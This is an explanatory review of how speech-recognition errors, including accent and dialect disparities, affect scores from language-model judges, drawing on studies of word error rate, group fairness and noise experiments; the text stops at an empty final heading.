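# How Transcription Errors Affect the Scores Given by AI Judges

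## How a transcript becomes a score, and where errors enter

Many automatic evaluators of speech use two models in sequence. The first is automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, or the recogniser, which turns a recording into text. The second is the judge, which scores the text; in most recent systems it is a large language model. Developers have built these evaluators to mark spoken language tests and job interviews, screen people for illness and rate the speech of other AI systems. The judge normally receives only the transcript, so it cannot check the recording if the recogniser drops a word or swaps it for another.

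*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that a speech recogniser identifies the speech sounds in a recording, combines them with patterns from its training data about which words tend to follow which, and outputs the most probable sentence. Suppose a patient answers an automated follow-up call and says "I have not taken the tablets". The judge receives the transcript with an instruction, such as to rate from 0 to 100 how closely the patient is following the treatment, and returns a number. If the number is below 50, a nurse phones the patient. But if the recogniser outputs "I have now taken the tablets", the judge can return a 95, which is a correct score for that transcript, and the patient doesn't get the call they need.

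An image captioner or a text scanner can play the same role as the speech recogniser, because the judge again reads a text instead of seeing the original photograph or handwritten essay. Much of the same reasoning applies, but the evidence discussed here comes mainly from speech.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person first makes a careful transcript of the recording, the reference transcript. Software then aligns the recogniser's output with it and counts substitutions (S), where one word has replaced another, deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing, and insertions (I), where the output has a word that nobody said. With N the number of words in the reference transcript:

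WER = (S + D + I) / N

The patient's sentence, "I have not taken the tablets," has six words. The transcripts "I have now taken the tablets" and "I have not taken those tablets" each contain one substitution, so both have a word error rate (WER) of 1/6, about 17%, although only the first reverses the meaning.

On a public leaderboard that Harrington and colleagues cite, the best recognisers have a WER of around 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's open-source recogniser Whisper, on five minutes of spontaneous conversation from each of thirteen young British men with regional accents, and found 1,341 errors, about 10% of the transcripts' content. They then read every substitution in context. By their judgement, 88.5% failed to keep the original meaning, though their standard was strict enough that "I don't know that" for "I didn't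 know that" counted as a failure. In 26.5% of substitutions, the meaning was lost but the text still made sense and sounded like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". These are more worrying for a chained evaluator, because a person checking the transcript would have trouble spotting them, and a judge with no access to the audio has even less information to work with.

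WER also depends on what the tester chooses to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* follows the common practice of removing filler words such as "uh" and "um" from both transcripts before counting errors. This suits customers who want a clean record of a meeting, but it also means that a recogniser can delete every hesitation without raising its WER, even though hesitations may be what a fluency test is meant to measure.

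*An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to test how well WER predicts errors in later steps. One wrote questions about a reference transcript, a second answered them once from the reference and once from the ASR transcript, and a third counted how often the two answers differed in meaning. On recordings of political proceedings, moving from the medium to the large version of Whisper cut WER from 36.6% to 19.0%, but the share of changed answers fell only from 47.4% to 43.5%. Some of those changes probably come from variation in the language models themselves, which the experiment did not measure because it had no control in which the second model answered twice from the same text. Even so, that variation would not easily explain the weak link between WER and changed answers.

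Some proposed measures, such as *SMART* (2026), count errors by their effect on meaning. These improve on WER, but no general measure can determine how harmful an error is, because that depends on the judge's task. Transcribing "they was" as "they were" preserves the meaning but hides a mistake that a grammar test should catch.

### What becomes of an error

Once an error is in the transcript, the judge may ignore it, repair it from context or be misled by it. The recogniser may also have erased something the judge needed, possibly without leaving any sign in the transcript.

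Harmless errors are common and can produce a high word error rate (WER). In a clinical example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), the recogniser transcribed a patient's "feeling" as "sitting". The WER was 0.33, but clinicians saw no clinical impact because the conversation made the meaning clear. In another transcript, with a WER of only 0.12, "not throat" became "not so", and the clinicians rated the impact as significant because the patient had been denying a symptom.

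Language models can correct many transcription errors when the surrounding words provide enough context. When Pulikodan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to correct the smallest Whisper model's transcripts of the political recordings, WER fell from 44.1% to 21.5%. The same request raised WER from 2.8% to 4.3% on another recogniser's transcripts of clearly read speech. Newer models may well do better on both, but no model can reliably correct "I have now taken the tablets" from the sentence alone, because nothing in it looks wrong.

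*VākQA* (2026), a test of question answering in spoken Telugu, includes a clear example of a transcription error misleading a model. The recogniser replaced the word for ringworm in a question with an unrelated word that sounds similar. The model answered "fungus" when given the correct text and "heat" when given the ASR transcript.

Unlike the other kinds of error, erased evidence can get worse with a better recogniser. In *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested chains in which a speech recogniser feeds a language model, using recordings of non-native speakers reading set English sentences. The language model compared each set sentence with the ASR transcript and was meant to treat any difference as a mispronunciation. Llama-3.1-8B caught 12.1% of the mispronounced words when the transcripts came from the small version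 of Whisper, but only 8.4% when they came from the large version. Liu and colleagues suspect that stronger recognisers, being robust to accents, output the word the learner was aiming for. That is the right behaviour for dictation, but here it removed the mispronunciations from the transcript, so a learner would get a better report than the recording deserved.

Disfluencies are easy to lose in the same way. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) notes that Whisper tends to delete the hesitations of older speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that CrisperWhisper, whose developers advertise near-perfect detection of filled pauses, transcribed 93% of them accurately but only 30–56% of word-level disfluencies, such as repeated or broken-off words. Harrington and colleagues also found that one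 eleven-second stretch of around 50 words was missing from the output.

### Splitting the chain's error in two

A final score can be wrong because of the transcript, because of the judge, or both. To separate them, run the judge twice on each recording, once on the ASR transcript and once on the reference transcript, and get a trusted human score of the original recording. The difference between the judge's two scores is the transcription effect. Averaged over any group of speakers,

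chain's error = transcription effect + judge's error on reference transcripts

where the chain's error is its score minus the human score. This is an identity and needs no assumptions: the score on the reference transcript appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) uses the same logic for a question-answering system, feeding in the clean original text to isolate the loss due to ASR errors.

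The two parts can add up or cancel. Here are some invented averages on a 100-point scale:

| | Transcription effect | Judge's error on reference transcripts | Chain's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Group B, if the errors add up | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Group B, if they partly cancel | −4 | +3 | −1 |

In the last row, both groups have the same total error, so a test of the final scores alone would find no gap. If the operator then installs a better recogniser that brings group B's transcription effect to −1 as well, group B's error becomes +2 and a three-point gap opens, even though every component is at least as good as before. Where the errors add up instead of cancelling, the same upgrade halves the gap from six points to three. The remaining three points were not caused by the recogniser.

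In the split, the judge's error on reference transcripts includes the effect of anything that even a perfect transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, if the human scorers took it into account. Reference transcripts can also contain errors and gaps left by the people who made them. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and despite extensive phonetic training they missed several errors in the first rounds. They also left out 69 stretches of speech that they could not make out, although the recogniser had produced text for 57 of them.

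An average can also hide many individual changes. In *VākQA*, ASR transcripts made the result worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. These changes partly offset each other in the mean, but that doesn't help a person whose score dropped.

### Random error and group-dependent error

Random error raises some scores and lowers others, regardless of who is speaking, and averages out to zero. It weakens the link between score and true quality. Statisticians measure this with reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences. If true quality and the error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, each has a variance of 100, so reliability is 0.5 and the correlation between score and true quality is √0.5, about 0.71. If the error's standard deviation is 5 points instead, reliability is 0.8 and the correlation is about 0.89.

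Group-dependent error has a rate or direction that differs between groups of speakers. It can shift one group's scores relative to another's, and collecting more recordings does not remove the shift. Recognisers make more errors on some accents than on others, which is an obvious way for group-dependent error to enter a chained evaluator's scores. A transcription effect will usually mix both kinds of error. The *VākQA* figures, with harm more than twice as frequent as help, look like scatter plus a downward shift.

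Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of error is present. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient notes in which a drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. An annotator that mislabelled 15% of notes at random shrank the estimated effect to 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate, but it missed a quarter of the real side effects among treated patients and only 1% among untreated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but mostly missed side effects among untreated patients, which gave an estimate of 1.43. The second and third annotators were more accurate than the first, but their estimates were further from the true effect, one too low and the other too high.

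When the judge returns a label such as pass or fail, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly good responses that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad ones that it fails. An analyst who knows both can work back from observed pass rates to true ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) explains that bias can differ between two groups even when sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8 for everyone. A group in which 80% of responses are good gets a pass rate of 76%, and a group in which 40% are good gets 48%, so a true difference of 40 points is measured as 28.

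Crayton also shows how a pooled figure can mislead. The study compared language models' answers under six kinds of prompt, with no speech involved, and checked an automatic scorer against another language model as the reference. Across all prompts, the scorer's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. That spread could be partly due to chance, since there were only 48 responses per prompt. But in a larger matched sample, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer and 2.3 using the reference model.

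### Why random error can still harm one group at a pass mark

Random error has a roughly fair effect on group averages, but if there is a pass mark, it becomes unfair whenever one group's scores are noisier than another's.

Suppose true quality averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the error has a standard deviation of 5 points in group A and 10 in group B, and the pass mark is 70. A candidate whose true quality is 75 should pass, but fails 16% of the time in group A and 31% of the time in group B. A candidate at 65 should fail, but passes at those same rates. The larger error therefore hurts group B's stronger candidates and helps its weaker ones. In *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) prove a version of this for candidates who are either skilled or unskilled. With the same tests and the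 same threshold for everyone, the noisier group has more wrongful rejections and more wrongful acceptances.

Group B's overall pass rate can still look healthy. At a pass mark of 70, 24% of group B pass against 19% of group A, because noisier scores spread further into the tail. At a pass mark of 50, group B passes less often, at 76% against 81%. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a selector takes the highest scores regardless of group, the noisier group is over-represented if fewer than half of candidates get through and under-represented if more than half do. An auditor who compares only pass rates could therefore conclude that a selective test favours group B, even though it rejects that group's best candidates more often than group A's.

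The standard way to make scores more precise is to collect more interviews or test items, which works only if the errors are independent from one item to the next. In that case, by a formula in Cohen and colleagues, group B in this example would need four times as many items as group A for its scores to be equally precise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, distinguishes noise, which varies from one judgement to the next and can be averaged out, from bias, which recurs in every judgement an evaluator makes. A recogniser that confuses a speaker's vowels in the first answer is likely to confuse them in the second, so extra answers would do little to make that speaker's score more accurate.

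## Speech recognition errors across dialects and accents of English

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of how much recognisers' errors differ between groups of English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues ran commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER across the five systems was 0.35 for the Black speakers and 0.19 for the white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest WERs, at 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23.

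The difference was even larger for nearly useless transcripts. The five systems' average WER was above 0.5 for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

The interviews came from two existing collections. The Black speakers lived in the rural town of Princeville, North Carolina, in Washington DC and in Rochester, New York. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. Because age and gender also affect recognition, Koenecke and colleagues used propensity scores to match the two groups. They cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds, fitted a model that predicts a speaker's race from age, gender and clip length, and paired clips from the two groups with almost identical predicted probabilities. This left 2,141 clips from each group.

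Recognisers of that period generally had an acoustic model for the sounds and a language model for the word sequences. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to the acoustic model. Vocabulary could not explain it, because Google's system, for example, had at least 98.7% of the Black speakers' words in its vocabulary and 98.6% of the white speakers'. The companies' language models were not public, so Koenecke and colleagues tested similar public ones, including GPT-2. Its perplexity, roughly the number of reasonable options for the next word, was 45 for the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 for the white speakers'. The Black speakers' wording was, if anything, easier to predict, probably in part because they used fewer different words.

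The most direct evidence came from 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The WER was still about twice as high for the Black speakers with most of the systems. With Microsoft's, it was 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers. Wording therefore can't explain the gap on those phrases. But the phrases came from the same recordings, so the test can't separate the effect of pronunciation from that of sound quality.

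### The objection about recordings

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) argued in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that sound quality was part of the problem. They call this confounding by provenance, because where a recording comes from determines both whose speech is on it and how good the equipment was. They ran a later recogniser, Whisper large-v2, on the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which had supplied the Black speakers' interviews. The WER was 56% for Princeville, where the interviewers had used tape, and 25 to 27% for two places in Georgia with digital recordings.

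They then found a professionally recorded documentary in which Princeville residents gave similar interviews. On 316 utterances from the film, the WER was 29%, about half the figure for the tapes. Some of the improvement may have come from the film's editors choosing clear speech, or from people speaking more carefully on camera, but the difference in recording quality very likely contributed too.

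But the objection explains only part of the 2020 result. Koenecke and colleagues had Black speakers from three places, and only the Princeville recordings, which covered 21 of the 73 speakers, were on tape. The Washington recordings were digital and dated from 2016, yet their median WER was 0.31, against 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento and 0.15 for those in Humboldt County. Rochester's recordings were also digital, and their median was 0.20. Rochester differed from Washington in how much dialect its speakers used. In a sample of 150 clips, a linguist counted 0.047 features of African American English per word in Rochester, 0.088 in Washington and 0.19 in Princeville, and the error rates rose in the same order. Li and colleagues also accept that recognisers still do worse on African American English, although their data included no white speakers, so they could not measure the remaining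 gap.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems, as they stood in 2022, on recordings of 16 people from the Pacific Northwest. Under the same recording conditions, each person read a list of words inside the sentence "write ___ today". The average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers. IBM's system had a WER of 21% for both African American and white speakers.

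Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four speech recognisers on home-care patients' conversations with nurses. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients, according to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on AI note-taking in nursing. The gap between Black and white speakers is probably smaller than the 2020 averages suggest, but it also appears in recordings other than the Princeville tapes.

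### Recognisers released since 2021

Developers have since trained recognisers on far more speech, which might have closed the gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets that the systems' developers had not used for evaluation. The datasets cover British and Irish dialects and people who speak English as a second language, but not African American English. In each dataset, Metzger and colleagues compared a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average WER.

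The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and mainstream US speakers. It shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, the British and Irish recordings, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. In the other, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers' English still had a gap of 10 points.

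Progress may be somewhat better than this sounds. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline in the gap. Choosing the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gaps large by design. Some developers had aims other than accurate English. The largest setback came with MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. Its WER for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper.

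Still, such setbacks affected mainstream US speakers much less. On the dataset with the 65-point rise, when a later system did worse than an earlier one, it did so by an average of 14.1 points for the Nkore accent and 2.7 points for mainstream US speech. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to what developers measure. Of the 61 benchmark tests in the developers' own reports, only 12 consider accent diversity at all, while mainstream US English is always included. A developer will therefore quickly notice if a new version gets worse at mainstream US English, but may never notice if it gets worse at another accent. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen led a public leaderboard with a WER of about 5%, but its WER on Nkore-accented speech was 10 points higher than that of a version of Whisper more than two years older. An operator who upgrades a chained evaluator's recogniser based on a leaderboard can therefore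 make the transcripts worse for some of the people it scores.

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine open-weight recognisers of three types to see whether the recogniser's design matters. Wav2Vec2 converts sound to letters without a language model. Whisper learns word patterns from the transcripts in its training data. The newest type, which includes Qwen3-ASR, Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech, feeds the audio into a large language model already trained on text. Most of that text is standard English, so there was reason to fear that these systems would transcribe dialect speech as something closer to standard English.

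For ethnicity they used Fair-Speech, in which Americans read the same set of prompts, and for accent they used Common Voice, in which volunteers read a variety of sentences. These are the WERs, in percent, for seven of the nine recognisers:

| Recogniser | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
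| Whisper-medium | 9.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Of the seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine recognisers. With Whisper-large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers could have been due to chance.

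Ginjala and colleagues conclude that adding a pretrained language model does not amplify racial bias. They measure bias by dividing the highest group WER by the lowest, and among the reasonably accurate recognisers, Granite-Speech-8B had the lowest ratio, at 2.28. But this ratio depends heavily on which group has the lowest WER, and for Whisper that was Asian speakers. The WER gap between Black and white speakers is 0.8 points with Whisper-large-v3, 2.6 with Whisper-medium, and at least 3.4 with each of the five recognisers built on a pretrained language model. The recognisers also differ in their training data, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of the language model.

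The table also suggests that the fairest recogniser may depend on how the scores are used. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers of all nine recognisers, but it was so accurate for white speakers that the gap between the two groups was 5.7 points. If a health screen compares each patient with a fixed standard, Black patients are probably better off with Qwen3-ASR. If an employer ranks candidates against each other, Whisper-large-v3 might change their order less, assuming that errors affect both groups' scores in the same way.

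On the 511 recordings with Indian accents, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher WER than the much smaller Whisper-medium, so it would be a bad choice for Indian speakers. It was better at recognising the words that people said, with a substitution rate of 8.3% against 10.0% for Whisper-medium. But its insertion rate was 9.62%, compared with 1.53% for Whisper-medium and 0.96% for Whisper-large-v3 itself on US accents. Ginjala and colleagues sorted the 495 insertions and found that 43% came from loops, in which the recogniser keeps repeating a phrase, and 9% were fabrications that changed the meaning. The rest were mostly plausible sentence-filling words. One loop can insert dozens of words, so a fairly small number of ruined transcripts may account for much of the increase. That would be worse for the people affected than if everyone's transcripts had a few extra errors.

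Pauses and background noise can also create a gap in error rates between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as each recording, Whisper-small's WER roughly quadrupled for African accents and hardly changed for Canadian ones. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER on Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER on Canadian accents fell slightly. These are reasons to test a recogniser on the kind of recordings it will receive, which for interviews probably include pauses and background noise.

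### Pronunciation and grammar

African American English has its own regular patterns of pronunciation and grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured how much one pattern of each kind adds to the WER. The pronunciation pattern was consonant cluster reduction, as when "test" sounds like "tes", and the grammatical pattern was the null copula, or leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". They ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from CORAAL. They compared only utterances by African American speakers in that collection, which avoids comparing Black and white speakers recorded on different equipment.

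Omitting "is" or "are" raised WER much more than reducing a word-final cluster did. Among utterances without any of the clusters under study, WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher when the speaker omitted "is" or "are" than when the speaker said it. Reduced clusters raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five recognisers this effect disappeared when the analysis counted each utterance only once. Reduction mostly affected the transcription of the word itself, which had 1.2 to 2.2 times the odds of being transcribed exactly when speakers pronounced the full cluster. In utterances with both patterns, the two effects seemed to add up, although the data could not rule out a moderate interaction.

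Some of the grammar effect may come from recognisers adding the missing word. If someone says "she happy about the new job they offered" and the recogniser inserts "is" after "she", that one error in eight words makes the WER 12.5%, about the size of the whole effect. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the recognisers output at that point in the sentence. But the effect was just as large with the two versions of wav2vec 2.0, which they ran without a separate language model, so corrections by a language model are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

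The estimate for pronunciation is less certain. Software labelled which clusters were reduced, and two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed only 60% of the time. Mislabelling tends to make a real effect look smaller. On the other hand, wav2vec 2.0 sometimes wrote "tes" for a reduced "test", which matches the sound but counts as an error because CORAAL uses standard spelling. The recognisers were also weak by current standards. The best, the smallest English version of Whisper, had a WER of 28.5%. Larger or better-trained versions of the other recognisers made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce either effect. That gives some reason to expect the pattern to persist, though the numbers could differ for a 2026 system.

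These results may seem to contradict Koenecke and colleagues, who blamed pronunciation. I think they are compatible.

The clips in the 2020 study averaged 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones, so pronunciation had seven times as many chances to cause an error. The test on identical phrases also excluded differences in grammar by design. Dialect grammar was harder for GPT-2 to predict where it did occur, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Pronunciation and grammar probably both contribute to the gap, but neither study measured how much of the total each one explains.

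Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the acoustic models had been trained on too little speech from Black Americans. Li and colleagues tried adding more by training Whisper further on CORAAL. The average WER fell from 34% to 27% on CORAAL recordings held back from training, but rose from 29% to 82% on the Princeville documentary. Extra training on one collection can evidently fit a recogniser to that collection without making it better at transcribing the dialect in general.

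### Which errors a judge could notice

Scott and colleagues give examples in which the recogniser transcribed "caught" as "cot", "test" as "tess" and "pen" as "pin". A judge could probably work out from context what "I passed the tess" means, but "She lent me a pin" reads as a normal sentence, just as "I have now taken the tablets" does.

Recognisers with strong language models probably leave fewer visible clues in their transcripts. After a first look at their transcripts, Mojarad and Tang report that wav2vec 2.0 often spelled words as they were pronounced, such as "dat" for "that", while Whisper more often produced the standard form or a different word. Li and colleagues explain that a recogniser's language model can override the acoustic evidence. This usually makes the transcript more accurate, but the remaining errors are more likely to be real words in plausible sentences.

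When a speech recogniser changes a speaker's grammar to standard English, the transcript doesn't show the change. Changing "they was" to "they were", or "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor", makes no difference to a judge scoring content, but it can raise the speaker's score on a test of standard English grammar. Transcription errors can therefore favour the group whose speech is transcribed less accurately.

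Other changes to dialect grammar alter the meaning. In African American English, "she be working late" means that she regularly works late, and changing it to "she's working late" loses the sense of habit. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested two recognisers on this habitual "be", using more than 100 hours of speech. Both made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". A recogniser might turn "be comin'" into "became", for example, which replaces a habit with a past event. A judge's ability to notice the error depends on whether the rest of the sentence still makes sense.

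Invented text ranges from obvious to undetectable without the audio. For a recording of "Boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", Whisper-large-v3 output "the 1st day of the 1st day of" and kept going. A judge could easily flag that transcript for human review but could not recover the original sentence. In another transcript, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which would fit into almost any conversation. Invented text is also a concern in medical transcripts, where a fluent false sentence could enter a patient's record. A judge that listens to the recording might catch the error, but such judges can also have accent biases.

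These errors can change how groups compare. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that classifies what tutors say to their students, and found that both the recogniser and the classifiers that used its transcripts were less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors. The Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk on human transcripts, but that advantage was no longer evident on the ASR transcripts. Training the recogniser further on Black speakers' recordings reduced the problem but did not remove it. Koenecke and colleagues had warned of similar harm in job interviews scored by software, though a gap in WER alone can't show how much an interview score will change.

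## Experiments that add noise and measure the effect downstream

Researchers can measure how transcription errors affect scores by creating the errors themselves. They take one set of texts, add errors in increasing amounts, and run the same model on every version. Only the errors differ between versions, so they must have caused any consistent change in the output. The result is a dose-response curve, with the amount of error as the dose. Comparing groups of speakers is a poor way to measure this effect, because people with different accents also say different things and use different microphones.

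Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) describe a general procedure in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*. They convert reference transcripts to speech with software, add echo and increasingly loud background noise, transcribe each version with a speech recogniser, and have a language model perform its task on each transcript. They define the noise-toleration point as the lowest WER at which the task score is significantly below the score on the reference transcripts. For four language models summarising meetings, this point was between 0.07 and 0.3. It depends on the size of the test as well as the model, because a small test has wide margins of error and can detect only a large drop.

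### Korean spoken questions

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) used 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a reading test in which a written passage contains the answer to each question. One synthetic voice read all the questions aloud. Jung and Choi mixed the speech with noise at seven levels, from speech 20 decibels louder than the noise to 10 decibels quieter, and transcribed it with Whisper-large-v3. Four language models then received each transcribed question with the original passage. In one example, a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar became one about the calendar of "the first dynasty".

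Jung and Choi measured transcription errors by the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but with characters instead of words, because Korean word boundaries are ambiguous. They scored the answers by F1, here the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. These are the F1 scores, with the CER in brackets:

| Model | Written question | Clean speech (0.03) | +5 dB (0.07) | 0 dB (0.11) | −5 dB (0.26) | −10 dB (0.50) |
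|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.623 | 0.556 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.666 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.710 | 0.580 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.808 | 0.718 | 0.586 |

From clean speech onwards, F1 falls almost linearly as CER rises, by 0.04 to 0.06 for every 0.10 of CER, depending on the model. There is no obvious threshold below which errors are harmless. Scores seem to hold up well until the noise is about as loud as the speech and then collapse, mostly because the recogniser makes few errors before that point and many after it.

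Jung and Choi conclude that the bottleneck is information lost in transcription, not the skill of the language model. At the noisiest level, all four models kept a similar share of the scores they got on written questions, between 63% and 71%, and the weakest model, SOLAR, kept the most. If more skilled models were better able to work out what the speaker had asked, they should have kept a larger share.

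That conclusion seems broadly right but a little too strong. Qwen2.5-32B kept 68% of its score and Qwen2.5-7B kept 63%, so the larger model in that family recovered somewhat more. All four models are also weak by current standards. A better model might infer from a passage on the Qing calendar that a question about "the first dynasty" probably meant the Qing dynasty.

The steps after transcription can also increase the loss. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* compared four question-answering systems that used the same language model but searched for documents in different ways. The gap in scores between clean text and a synthetic Nigerian-accented voice was 36 to 67% larger for the most elaborate system than for the simplest. The elaborate system searches repeatedly, so it can build new queries around a name the recogniser got wrong. It still scored higher than the simplest system on the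 accented voice.

### Which errors did the damage

In 1,206 cases, the transcript of a Korean question differed from the original by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on these was 0.647, lower than its average of 0.761 at 0 dB, where the recogniser got about 11% of characters wrong. Jung and Choi explain that many Korean word elements of Chinese origin are a single syllable, so one wrong character can change the question's meaning. But they give no score for the same questions without the error. Questions with unusual names are probably harder both to transcribe and to answer, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

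About 88% of the single-character errors were in content words, and the rest were in grammatical particles. F1 was 0.643 for errors in content words and 0.677 for errors in particles, but with only 150 particle errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues have better evidence on which words matter, because they corrected one type of word at a time and ran the task again. For summaries and question answering, correcting names usually improved the results most for the amount of correction. Correcting all the content words in their worst transcripts lowered the WER from about 0.9 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini summarized these corrected transcripts much better than uncorrected transcripts that also had a WER of 0.4.

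### Warning the model, or letting it hear the audio

The easiest remedy would be to warn the language model that the transcript may be wrong. Jung and Choi added a note to the prompt that said the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer the original intent. On average across the seven noise levels, the note lowered SOLAR's F1 by 0.037 and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.008, and changed the two 32B models' scores by less than 0.006. The largest gain was 0.0055, for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 7% of what that model had lost to transcription errors. Jung and Choi tried only one wording, and the models had to give an answer. A warning might be more useful if the judge could send a doubtful transcript to a person.

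Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) found that letting a model reason at length before answering recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to typing errors, but none of that lost when they reworded questions in the style of speech.

Jung and Choi also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes the spoken question as input and is built on the same language model as Qwen2.5-7B. It beat the chain of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B at every noise level, with an F1 of 0.850 against 0.813 on clean speech and 0.630 against 0.518 at the noisiest level. On clean speech, it even beat Qwen2.5-7B given the error-free written question, which scored 0.819, so avoiding transcription errors doesn't explain the whole lead. The audio model was probably also better at the task. But its lead tripled as the noise increased, which is stronger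 evidence that avoiding transcription helped. Some of the information missing from the transcripts must still have been in the recordings, and the audio model could use it. This is promising for judges that take recordings as input, although they can have accent biases of their own.

### From answering to judging

Jung and Choi measured how errors in a question affect the answer. The passage containing the answer was intact, whereas a judge has to score the damaged text itself. An error in a question will rarely improve the answer, but an error in a transcript can raise a score, for example when the recogniser corrects a language learner's grammar. The Korean figures are therefore no basis for predicting how many points a judge would add or take away.

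Their main lesson should still apply to a judge that looks for specific facts, such as whether a patient took a particular drug. If the transcript names the wrong drug and the surrounding text doesn't reveal the error, a better judge won't help. A judge that gives one overall score to a long answer may tolerate errors better, as the meeting summarisers did. Labelling emotions from transcripts is closer to judging than question answering is. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that transcription errors reduced language models' accuracy at this task, but that accuracy was fairly stable within certain ranges of WER.

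### Judges that screen text for social bias

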